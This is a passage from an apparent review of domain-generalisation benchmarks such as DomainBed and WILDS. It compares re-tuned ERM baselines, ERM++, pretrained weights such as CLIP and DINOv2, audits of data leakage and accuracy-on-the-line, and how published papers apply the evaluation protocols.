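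| ResNet-50 | no | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |

The averages the paper prints for the two augmented rows, 62.8% and 66.6%, are correct only if they include the two MNIST datasets, which do not use a ResNet. Averaged over the five datasets in the table, the larger network adds 5.3 points, about four times CORAL's 1.3-point lead over ERM on the same datasets.

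Augmentation adds 0.8 points with ResNet-50 and 0.6 with ResNet-18, but all of the gain comes from Terra Incognita, and the average on the other four datasets falls slightly. Some of Terra Incognita's camera-trap photographs are black-and-white night images, so training on randomly greyed copies may help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the ImageNet weights were already trained with augmentation, which would already have provided part of the benefit. They also suggest that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet itself, but later experiments with ResNet-50 contradict this.

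### Batch size and checkpoints in WILDS

In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie and colleagues changed very little of the official WILDS code. On FMoW, the satellite-image dataset, they reduced the batch size from 64 to 20, tripled the learning rate to 0.0003, and saved checkpoints every 200 steps instead of every 1,000. The table compares their results with the published ERM baseline and with Fish, a method for domain shift that tries to make the gradients from different domains agree. Standard deviations are in brackets.

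| Training | ID test accuracy | OOD test accuracy | OOD accuracy, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM as published, batch 64 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 32.3 (1.3) |
| ERM re-run, batch 64 | 58.7 | 51.9 | 31.4 (0.9) |
| ERM, batch 32 | 59.3 | 52.5 | 33.6 (1.6) |
| ERM, batch 20 | 59.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 (0.3) |
| ERM, batch 20, higher learning rate | 62.3 | 55.6 | 34.8 (1.5) |
| Fish | – | 51.8 | 34.6 (0.2) |

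On the main metric, worst-region accuracy, Fish is 2.3 points ahead of the published baseline and 0.2 points behind the best re-tuned one. On overall accuracy, the re-tuned ERM leads by 3.8 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fish, because Irie and colleagues took its score from the WILDS leaderboard and did not try smaller batches with it. A careful search might have improved Fish too.

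The smaller batch accounts for most of the gain in the worst region (31.4% to 34.4%), and the difference is large relative to the noise ($t = 5.5$, p-value about 0.005). With the number of epochs fixed, batches of 20 also mean about three times as many updates, so the gain could equally come from longer training. The higher learning rate raised overall accuracy by three points but hardly changed the worst region.

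From the first re-run to the last, ID accuracy rose by 3.6 points and OOD accuracy by 3.7, so the gap between them barely changed. By the standard WILDS proposes, Irie and colleagues improved the model without making it more robust. The same may be true of some new methods, but the comparison doesn't include Fish's ID scores, so we can't check this for Fish.

The iWildCam result is weaker. Irie and colleagues kept the official training settings and only saved checkpoints more often, every 1,000 steps instead of once per epoch, which gave them about eight times as many to choose from. The best macro F1 on the validation cameras rose from 36.2 to 38.3. Some rise was to be expected, because the highest of a hundred scores on the same photographs tends to beat the highest of twelve. Koh and colleagues had already got 37.4 with the official settings, so the gain over the published baseline is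 only 0.9 points. Validation scores on this dataset are also a poor guide to test scores.

### ERM++

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, went further, collecting known improvements to ordinary training into a single recipe for DomainBed. They used DomainBed's default learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay with no random search, and made these changes:

- **Trainable batch normalisation.** DomainBed freezes these layers. ERM++ lets them train, and the noise from batch to batch acts as a mild form of regularisation.
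- **Weight averaging.** ERM++ uses the running average of the network's weights that Arpit and colleagues had proposed.
- **Full data.** A first run uses the validation images to decide how long to train. A second run then trains for that long on the training and validation images together.
- **Longer training.** Runs may last up to four times as long as before, with early stopping when validation accuracy no longer improves.
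- **Warm start.** For the first 500 steps only the new last layer trains. Its random initial weights would otherwise send large, noisy gradients through the pretrained network.
- **Better pretrained weights.** ERM++ starts from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with AugMix, which teaches a network to give consistent answers for differently altered copies of an image.

Teterwak and colleagues added the changes one at a time in the first version of their paper, and removed each from the finished recipe in the later version. The scores are averages over five datasets.

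| Change | Average after adding it | Loss when removed from the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable batch normalisation | 63.7 | 0.6 |
| Weight averaging | 66.0 | 3.0 |
| Full data | 66.5 | 1.2 |
| Longer training | 67.0 | 0.5 |
| Warm start | 67.3 | 0.2 |
| Early stopping | 67.6 | – |
| AugMix weights | 68.9 | 1.3 |

Weight averaging contributes the most by either measure. Its 3.0-point contribution is uncertain because the printed average without it (65.9%) doesn't match the PACS score of 72.3%. A PACS score of 82.3% would fit, so 72.3% is probably a misprint. The value of the full data is also unclear. On DomainNet, adding the validation images raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but removing them from the finished recipe lowered it by 5.0. In the supplement to the later version, Teterwak and colleagues credit warm start with 0.8 points, apparently because they leave out the separate row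 for longer training.

Most of these changes limit how far training moves the network from its pretrained weights. Teterwak and colleagues measured this distance as 58.1 with warm start and 122.5 without. They argue that pretraining images may be closer to the test domain than the training domains are. For example, a network pretrained on photographs, trained further on sketches and tested on photographs can easily lose the pretrained features it needs for the test.

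The strongest earlier results in their comparison came from two more complicated methods. MIRO adds a penalty that keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained network, and its best version also uses SWAD, the weight-averaging method described earlier. DIWA averages the weights of 20 to 60 separately trained networks.

| Method, all with ResNet-50 | Average accuracy | Training cost |
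|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | – |
| DIWA | 68.0 | 15 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1 | 2 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 | under 4 |
| ERM++ with the usual training length | 68.4 | 1 |
| ERM++ with the usual pretrained weights | 67.6 | – |

Compute is relative to ERM++ with the usual training length. ERM++ is 0.8 points ahead of the best earlier method, but would be 0.5 points behind with the same pretrained weights as its rivals. Judging by the last row, a collection of standard techniques roughly equals the best specialised methods of 2022, and better weights put it ahead.

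The choice of AugMix weights also involved the test domains. Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of ImageNet weights for the same ResNet-50 and adopted the one with the best average accuracy on test domains:

| Pretrained weights | ImageNet accuracy | Average on DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| TorchVision, the usual choice | 76.1 | 66.6 |
| AugMix | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Meal V2 | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| ResNet A1 | 80.4 | 62.3 |

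This is a mild form of oracle selection, with only four candidates, so the 1.3-point gain from AugMix is probably a little too high. The comparison also counts against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion about ImageNet accuracy, since ResNet A1 is 4.3 points more accurate than the usual weights on ImageNet but 4.3 points less accurate on DomainBed. Two papers that both report "ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet" could therefore have baselines several points apart.

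ERM++ also beat ERM on satellite images. When each of five FMoW regions was held out in turn, which is not the official WILDS split, ERM averaged 43.6% and ERM++ 48.1%, although warm start lowered the score slightly. On the phone-sensor data described earlier, ERM++ gained only 0.8 points on new datasets, so its advantage may be smaller on other kinds of input than on photographs.

### Larger pretrained models

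The later version of ERM++ also covers ViT-B, a vision transformer. Here Teterwak and colleagues trained only the attention layers and the new classifier, which raised the average from 77.0% to 78.6%. They again compared starting weights:

| Starting weights for ViT-B | Pretraining images | Average on DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.4 million | 65.3 |
| Larger version of ImageNet | 14 million | 67.5 |
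| CLIP | 400 million, with captions | 76.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million, without labels | 78.6 |

A transformer pretrained on ImageNet did worse than the ResNet-50 with the same kind of recipe (68.9%), so network size cannot explain the jump. Pretraining explains it, with a gain of 13.3 points between the first row and the last. Some of that gain may come from pretraining images that resemble the test domains.

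Plain ERM is a poor baseline for models like CLIP. With CLIP's weights and the older training recipe, ERM averaged 61.1% on the five datasets, less than it scored with a ResNet-50. CLIP averaged 68.3% with no further training, and ERM training made it worse on every dataset except Terra Incognita.

| Method, all starting from CLIP's ViT-B | Average on DomainBed |
|---|---|
| ERM | 61.1 |
| No further training | 68.3 |
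| MIRO | 73.7 |
| ERM++ | 76.9 |
| CAR-FT | 78.5 |

MIRO therefore scores 12.6 points above ERM and 5.4 above CLIP as downloaded, but below ERM++. CAR-FT beats ERM++ by 1.6 points when both start from the same weights. It uses CLIP's text encoder during training, which adds 63 million parameters. Teterwak and colleagues call that an unfair advantage, but anyone who downloads CLIP also gets the text encoder, so CAR-FT is a reasonable example of a method that beats a strong baseline. The ERM++ score of 78.6% matches CAR-FT's only because that run starts from DINOv2.

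The average score rose by 15.3 points from DomainBed's original ERM (63.3%) to ERM++ with DINOv2 (78.6%). Changes to training account for about 5.9 points: 4.3 from the ResNet-50 recipe with the usual weights and 1.6 from training only the attention layers. The other 9.4, about 60%, came with better weights and the new network. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the larger network had come first, with the old recipe and CLIP's weights, the score would have fallen by two points and the whole gain would have been attributed to the recipe.

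A larger pretrained model does not help on every dataset. On the held-out regions of FMoW, ERM++ scored 48.1% with a ResNet-50 and 48.2% with CLIP's ViT-B, but 54.8% with DINOv2.

### The highest scores on iWildCam

The same pattern appears on iWildCam. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists entries from 2022 and 2023 on its page *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. The table shows some of them beside the scores of Koh and colleagues.

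| Method | Network | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (Koh and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 31.0 |
| CORAL (Koh and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 32.8 |
| ABSGD | ResNet-50 | 33.0 |
| ERM | PNASNet | 38.5 |
| ERM | ViT-L | 41.4 |
| Model Soups | ViT-L | 43.3 |
| FLYP | ViT-L, larger input images | 46.0 |

ABSGD gives different training examples different weights, Model Soups averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks, and FLYP trains CLIP further with the same image–caption objective as in its pretraining. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ViT-L raised plain ERM by 10.4 points, while the best method on ResNet-50 gained 2.0. FLYP is 15.0 points above the original baseline, but ordinary fine-tuning of the larger model achieves at least 10.4 of those points, or about 70%. The remaining 4.6 points combine the effects of the method and a higher image resolution.

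Another Wizwand page, *Animal species (186 classes)*, ranks WiSE-FT first with 46.4. WiSE-FT takes a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. The page doesn't name the network, so WiSE-FT's 0.4-point lead over FLYP is weak evidence that it is the better method.

Some newer papers may not use the same data as the WILDS leaderboard. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), which proposes a way of regularising fine-tuning, describes iWildCam as having about 201,399 training images from 323 locations and 60,029 test images from 91 others. WILDS trains on 243 cameras and tests on 48. If the paper's experiments used the data it describes, its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

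### Gains that remain on equal terms

A stronger baseline usually shrinks a method's gain but rarely removes it completely, although it did for RSC on PACS. The next table uses the five-dataset averages for ResNet-50 reported in ERM++, plus DomainBed's own ERM result as the comparison for CORAL.

| Method | Gain over a weaker baseline | Gain over a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 1.3 over DomainBed's ERM (63.3) | 0.4 over ERM with SWAD (66.9) |
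| MIRO | 1.7 over ERM (64.2) | 0.5 over ERM++ (68.9) |
| DIWA | 3.8 over ERM (64.2) | 0.4 over ERM++ (68.9) |
| SWAD | 2.7 over ERM (64.2) | 0.3 over ERM++ without the full data (67.7) |

Much of the shrinkage in the gains from SWAD and DIWA occurs because both methods average weights, as ERM++ does, so the baseline already includes most of their benefit. MIRO and CORAL work differently, which makes their smaller gains more informative. Teterwak and colleagues may also have understated the gains from DIWA and MIRO. They averaged only three networks for DIWA, to save computing time, and took MIRO's penalty weights from its original paper without tuning them for the new recipe.

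Averaging hides larger differences between datasets. Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Terra Incognita and 1.6 on Office-Home, but lowered it by 1.0 on PACS. Adding DIWA raised accuracy on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The results for both combinations lack error bars, so readers cannot test whether a half-point difference is more than noise.

Results on a larger pretrained model are similarly mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods on CLIP's ViT-B/16. Its own method, SAE-FT, has the highest OOD macro F1 on iWildCam, ahead of a simple L2 penalty, but only matches that penalty on FMoW. The paper attributes this difference to CLIP starting out weak on camera-trap photographs and having to change more.

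The most detailed test of where a gain comes from is in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. Tien-Hung Nguyen and colleagues propose MESSI, which replaces part of a transformer with six small "expert" networks, and aligns features only between the domains that use the same expert. On four DomainBed datasets with training-domain validation, the averages were:

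| Method | Network | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 59.8 |
| ERM | DeiT-S | 61.9 |
| GMoE, an earlier method with experts | DeiT-S | 64.2 |
| MESSI | DeiT-S | 66.2 |

MESSI scores 6.4 points above the ResNet-50 baseline, but 2.1 of those points come from the change of network. On the same network, MESSI leads ERM by 4.3 points and GMoE by 2.0. In a control experiment on PACS, ERM scored 86.2%, the same network with experts but no alignment scored 89.1%, and MESSI scored 90.9%. The architecture therefore accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 points gained there, and the new training objective for 1.8.

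The paper doesn't make clear what its error bars mean, and the significance of those 1.8 points depends on it. The p-value is about 0.015 if the bars are standard deviations over the three seeds, and about 0.08 if they are standard errors. In the control, aligning all domains, as CORAL does, lowered accuracy to 87.1%, which also supports the claim that it matters which domains are aligned. Training MESSI takes about six times as long as training GMoE. A version of MESSI that needs less compute and uses a different alignment measure averaged 64.3%, almost the same as GMoE.

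MESSI's comparison omits ERM++. On the same four datasets, ERM++ averages 66.6% with a ResNet-50, slightly more than MESSI's 66.2% with a network of similar size. But ERM++ had better pretrained weights and also trained on the validation images, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better method. A direct test would add MESSI's experts and alignment to the ERM++ recipe and compare the result with ERM++ alone, starting both from the same weights.

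## Audits of the test datasets and of pretrained weights

Larger pretrained models raised DomainBed scores more than any training method did. That gain counts as domain generalisation only if the test domains were new to those models, and audits of pretraining data suggest that many were not. Other audits examine whether a method that ignored misleading patterns could beat ERM on the benchmarks' test domains.

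### What ImageNet weights already contain

Yu and five colleagues at Tsinghua University argue that when a network pretrained on ImageNet is tested on a domain of photographs, its score partly measures what it learned from ImageNet, when it should measure what it learned from the training domains. ImageNet consists mostly of labelled photographs. VLCS and Terra Incognita contain only photographs, and PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet each have a domain of photographs.

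To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 with ERM by fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, and by linear probing, which updates only the last layer and so keeps all the ImageNet features. With enough training data, fine-tuning should normally perform better.

| Test domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, art | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
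| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| VLCS, average | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |

On Office-Home, linear probing beat fine-tuning by 2.4 points, a slightly larger margin than CORAL's lead over ERM on that dataset in DomainBed. Freezing more of the network's layers also raised accuracy on several photograph-like test domains.

Linear probing did best where the test images looked most like ImageNet. Yu's group measured this similarity with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. The distance was 57 for Office-Home's real photographs, where linear probing was about 5% more accurate than fine-tuning in relative terms, and 210 for the PACS sketches, where linear probing was 40% less accurate.

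Fine-tuning can also perform worse because it damages good pretrained features, as Kumar and colleagues predict in theoretical work. This is compatible with Yu's argument, because the damage matters only if the ImageNet features already suited the test domain.

Yu's first recommendation is to start from random weights or from weights pretrained with a self-supervised method such as MoCo, which uses images without their labels. The table shows average accuracy on Office-Home.

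| Network | Pretraining | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | supervised | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Linear probing kept its advantage over fine-tuning when the size of the network changed, but lost it when the network was pretrained without labels. Yu's group takes this as a sign that less information leaks without labels. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because linear probing works only if the features already separate the classes in a simple way, and pretraining without labels does not aim for such features. With another self-supervised method, SimCLR-v2, linear probing scored 7.5% and fine-tuning 53.8%. Features that contain plenty of information about the test domain can therefore score poorly under linear probing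 because they need rearranging.

### Testing one model on several domains

The second leak that concerns Yu's group is oracle selection, whether done openly or hidden in the choice of search ranges. The group recommends testing each trained model on several domains, because a setting that happens to suit one domain is less likely to suit them all.

They checked this on DomainNet and on *NICO++* (2023), a dataset of 88,866 photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. They divided each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. The table gives the oracle's gain over training-domain validation, in points, when it chose a single model for one, two or three test domains.

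| Test domains | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The leak shrank in all four cases, but it was small to begin with. In DomainBed, oracle selection helped most on Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, which have only three and four domains, too few to hold out three and still train on several. Holding out more domains also makes the task harder, because fewer are left for training.

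### How the rankings changed

Yu's group then compared ten methods under the new rules, using self-supervised weights and testing each model on two domains for DomainNet and NICO++. They left out Terra Incognita because its results fluctuate too much, and averaged the scores over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet.

| Method | Old rules, supervised ResNet-50 | New rules, MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | New rules, MoCo-v3 ViT-B/16 |
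|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| Mixup | 69.6 | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 65.9 | 67.0 |

SWAD, which averages model weights, ranked first every time, beating ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. RSC had lost its published gain when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz re-ran it, but it rose from seventh place to second, and with MoCo-v2 weights it beat ERM by 2.2 points. Fishr and SagNet lost their leads.

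Yu's group concludes that the old rules may rank methods wrongly. However, the group changed more than the pretrained weights. It trained on DomainNet for 15,000 steps, because training had not converged after DomainBed's 5,000. It also lowered MMD's range of penalty weights tenfold, because MMD's training loss otherwise did not fall. MMD's DomainNet score rose from 23.4% to 39.3% with MoCo-v2. This rise probably explains most of MMD's climb from tenth place to fifth and has little to do with leaks.

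Some changes in rank also reflect tiny differences. On the ViT, RSC ranks second but beats ERM by only 0.2 points, and six methods are within 0.4 points of each other. Each method had one search over ten hyperparameter settings, and its two extra runs reused the best one, so the error bars don't include variation between searches.

Yu's group also compared the ranking of methods under each set of pretrained weights with the ranking from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised weights, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. This order fits their argument for self-supervised weights, but none of the correlations differs significantly from zero, which with ten methods requires about 0.65. The linear-probing results are therefore stronger evidence for the argument than the rankings are.

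Yu's group objects to crediting a training method with accuracy that came from the pretrained weights, but not to using strong pretrained weights in practice. Someone who wants the best accuracy in a new hospital should use them.

### Sketches and paintings in web-scale data

CLIP's training images came from the web and include drawings, paintings and cartoons as well as photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measures how much training on such non-photographic images, which it calls renditions, helps CLIP on test sets of renditions.

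An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. However, the training data still contained other images in the same styles. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so millions of sketches could remain after a particular sketch of a dog was removed.

To remove renditions from LAION-200M, a version of a public web dataset without duplicates, the researchers in the new study labelled 19,000 of its images, chosen at random, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, then set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a class belonged to it. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The classifiers also identified 57 million natural images.

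Finally, they trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying only the mix of images. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
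| random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. This is strong evidence because the models differed only in their data, and the ratio between the first and last rows stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold for larger datasets too, though CLIP's original training set was several times larger than any they tried.

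CLIP did generalise a little. The test sets have hundreds of classes, so 17.8% accuracy is far above chance, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, because a filter with 98% precision could let about a million unsuitable images into the natural-image set.

The test sets also needed cleaning. At least 5% of the images in DomainNet's real, clipart, painting and infograph domains are of the opposite kind, such as drawings among the photographs. A network trained on the other DomainNet domains may therefore have learned from images in the style of the held-out domain, regardless of its pretraining.

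The same doubt applies to methods that fine-tune CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note that recent methods combine web-scale pretrained features with features learned from the training domains, and that it is unclear whether the methods themselves are improving. In the comparisons described earlier, most of the rise in DomainBed averages came with new weights and a new network. A CLIP-based method's high score on paintings or sketches is therefore good evidence of its accuracy on those domains, but weak evidence of its accuracy on a domain missing from the web.

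### Accuracy on the line

Even with clean weights, a test set can fail to separate methods. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared the ID and OOD accuracy of a wide range of models. On many datasets, including iWildCam and FMoW from WILDS, models with higher ID accuracy almost always had higher OOD accuracy, and plotting one against the other gave points close to a straight line.

A method that makes models more robust should lift them above the line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore measured how far each of their CLIP models lay above the line for networks trained on ImageNet. On natural images, all the CLIP models lay about equally far above it. On renditions, the models trained only on natural images had the smallest gain over it.

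If models relied on harmful spurious correlations, those that exploited them most would have high ID accuracy and low OOD accuracy, and the points would slope downwards. The close fit to an upward-sloping line may mean that such correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that the usual test sets lack the kind of shift that would reveal them.

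### When a test set can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features.

1. In the training domains, a cue such as grass helps to predict the label, so ERM uses it.
2. In the test domain, the cue's link with the label changes.
3. The change is large enough that a model using the cue does worse there than one that ignores it.
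4. Models that rely more on the cue then score higher on ID data and lower on OOD data, and the upward line disappears.

The third step is the demanding one. A toy calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how much a cue has to change. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and a model has two measurements. The stable cue equals $y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second cue looks the same in training, but in the test domain it equals $a\,y$ plus noise, so $a$ is the share of its strength that survives. A model that adds the stable cue to $w$ times the second cue and predicts the sign of the sum has a test accuracy of

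$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + a\,w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. ERM would choose $w = 1$, which is best for the training data, and a perfectly invariant method would choose $w = 0$.

| Strength of the second cue in the test domain | Ignores it ($w=0$) | Uses it a little ($w=0.5$) | ERM ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, as in training | 84.1 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
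| $a=0.8$ | 84.1 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| $a=0.5$ | 84.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| $a=0$, no link with the label | 84.1 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| $a=-1$, reversed | 84.1 | 67.3 | 50.0 |

When the cue keeps 80% of its strength, ERM loses accuracy compared with training but still beats the invariant method by 5.7 points. ERM falls behind only when $a$ drops below 0.41. If the stable cue has strength $\mu_c$ and the other $\mu_s$, the threshold is

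$$a < \frac{\mu_c}{\mu_c + \sqrt{\mu_c^2+\mu_s^2}},$$

which is always below one half. In this model, a shortcut has to lose more than half its strength before avoiding it pays off.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) compares linear regressions that use only a causal feature with regressions that use every feature. The regression with every feature performed better when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, but the causal regression performed better when that relation reversed. The relation hardly changed in the datasets from an earlier comparison by Nastl and Hardt, so causal predictors had little chance to perform better there.

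The training domains matter as much as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the added domain, methods still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the others. When it matched 20% of the time, the gap nearly closed. This is because, if the reversed domain is the test domain and the domains are equally large, colour is right 80% of the time across the training domains in the first case and 63% in the second. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, so ERM should prefer colour in the first case and shape in the second.

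### Which datasets fail the test

Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, a strong correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. This makes the datasets "misspecified" for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The audit covered datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). iWildCam and FMoW are also misspecified by this criterion, because Miller and colleagues found strong correlations in both.

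Colored MNIST passes the audit only when the test domain is the one with the reversed colour correlation. When either of the other two domains is used for testing, ERM learns the digit shapes anyway instead of relying on colour. The audit also found harmful spurious correlations in CivilComments, the WILDS dataset on which the alternatives to ERM gained most.

The amount of training data can also affect how visible the problem is. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, on a version of Colored MNIST, ERM was 13 points less accurate than a model trained on grey images when there were 500 training images, but only 3 points less with 2,000. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3 points to 1. The paper suggests that methods built to remove spurious cues work best when the cue is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does in Colored MNIST, and are less suited to the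 subtler shifts in DomainBed's other datasets.

A dataset that looks safe on average can still contain groups of test examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a gradient-based search for such groups. The search found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the OOD test set.

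A search like this can also pick out mislabelled images, on which better models look worse because they disagree with the wrong label. But the selected groups are semantically coherent, which random labelling errors would not produce. The search needs test labels, so it can diagnose a benchmark but cannot be used to choose a model for an unseen domain.

### Two kinds of shift

In *OoD Bench* (2022), Ye and colleagues sort datasets by whether diversity shift or correlation shift dominates. Diversity shift occurs when the test data look unlike anything in the training set, as when a model trained on photographs and paintings is tested on pencil sketches. Colored MNIST is an example of correlation shift, because both colours appear in every domain and only their relation to the label changes. Ye and colleagues observe that much of the field's work has gone into datasets dominated by diversity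 shift, such as PACS and VLCS.

IRM was designed for correlation shift. A dataset dominated by diversity shift instead tests whether a network's features still work on unfamiliar images, and pretraining on varied images or augmentation can directly help with that. This fits the re-tuned baseline results, where pretrained weights and weight averaging helped more than any penalty.

Researchers disagree about which kind of shift a good benchmark should have. *NICO++* measures covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to labels, which correspond roughly to diversity and correlation shift. The paper reports that its dataset has the highest covariate shift and the lowest concept shift of the nine it plots, including PACS, Office-Home, iWildCam and FMoW, and presents this as an advantage. Under Salaudeen and colleagues' argument, low concept shift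 could be a weakness.

Both positions make sense for different purposes. If the same image has different correct labels in two domains, no method can be right in both, so concept shift can make a benchmark unfair. But the task stays solvable when the relation between background and label changes, and a method like IRM should handle that change. A single number for concept shift may not distinguish these cases.

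### Do realistic test sets need spurious correlations?

The main reply to Salaudeen and colleagues is that natural shifts are the ones that occur in deployment, which is why Koh and colleagues worked with experts in each field to choose the WILDS datasets. If a shortcut keeps most of its predictive value at the cameras or clinics where a model will run, the model should use it, and a benchmark where ERM scores well by doing so measures what its users care about.

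That defence is weaker where errors do serious harm and a shortcut can fail completely. Stanford HAI describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could do well in several hospitals and still miss the untreated patients it is meant to find. The tube is a natural spurious correlation, so a realistic dataset can meet the conditions of Salaudeen and colleagues. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change such correlations without anyone editing the images.

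If researchers keep only datasets on which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, ordinary training is certain to look bad. The results would show how methods cope with severe shortcuts but not how common those shortcuts are. A fair comparison also needs datasets without this pattern, and it should score the two kinds separately because gains on one could hide losses on the other in an average.

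A tie with ERM on DomainBed or WILDS may reflect the dataset as much as the method. In the toy calculation with $a = 0.8$, a method that removed the shortcut perfectly would trail ERM by almost six points. The narrow differences that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on datasets like PACS are therefore weak evidence that invariance methods cannot remove spurious cues. They are still good evidence that these methods don't help on that kind of data.

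The choice of test molecules cannot explain IRM's poor result on OGB-MolPCBA, because IRM did much worse than ERM even on the molecules it was trained on.

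## How published papers apply the protocols

Two papers that propose methods can both say they followed the same benchmark, whether DomainBed or WILDS, and still have run very different experiments. The six papers compared here illustrate the range, but the sample is small and not random, so it can't show how common each practice is.

Besides the weight-averaging study by Arpit and colleagues, they are:

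- Wang, Grigsby and Qi (2023), in *PGrad*, who train briefly on each domain in turn and then move the model along the main directions of the path it took.
- Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, who propose GENIE, an optimiser that stops a few weights from dominating training.
- Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, who penalise weights whose influence on the output varies between training domains.
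- Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, whose method, CRO, trains a classifier against the worst test domain that their causal assumptions allow.
- Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, whose method, SaCRL, picks one of three causal structures and applies the penalty that fits it.

| Paper | Settings per test domain | Repeats | What a repeat redoes | Chooses by accuracy on | Network | Baseline scores |
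|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 20 | 3 | the whole search | training domains, in the main results | ResNet-50 | re-run |
| Arpit and colleagues | 6, averaged | none | – | training domains, for checkpoints only | ResNet-50 | ERM re-run, others copied |
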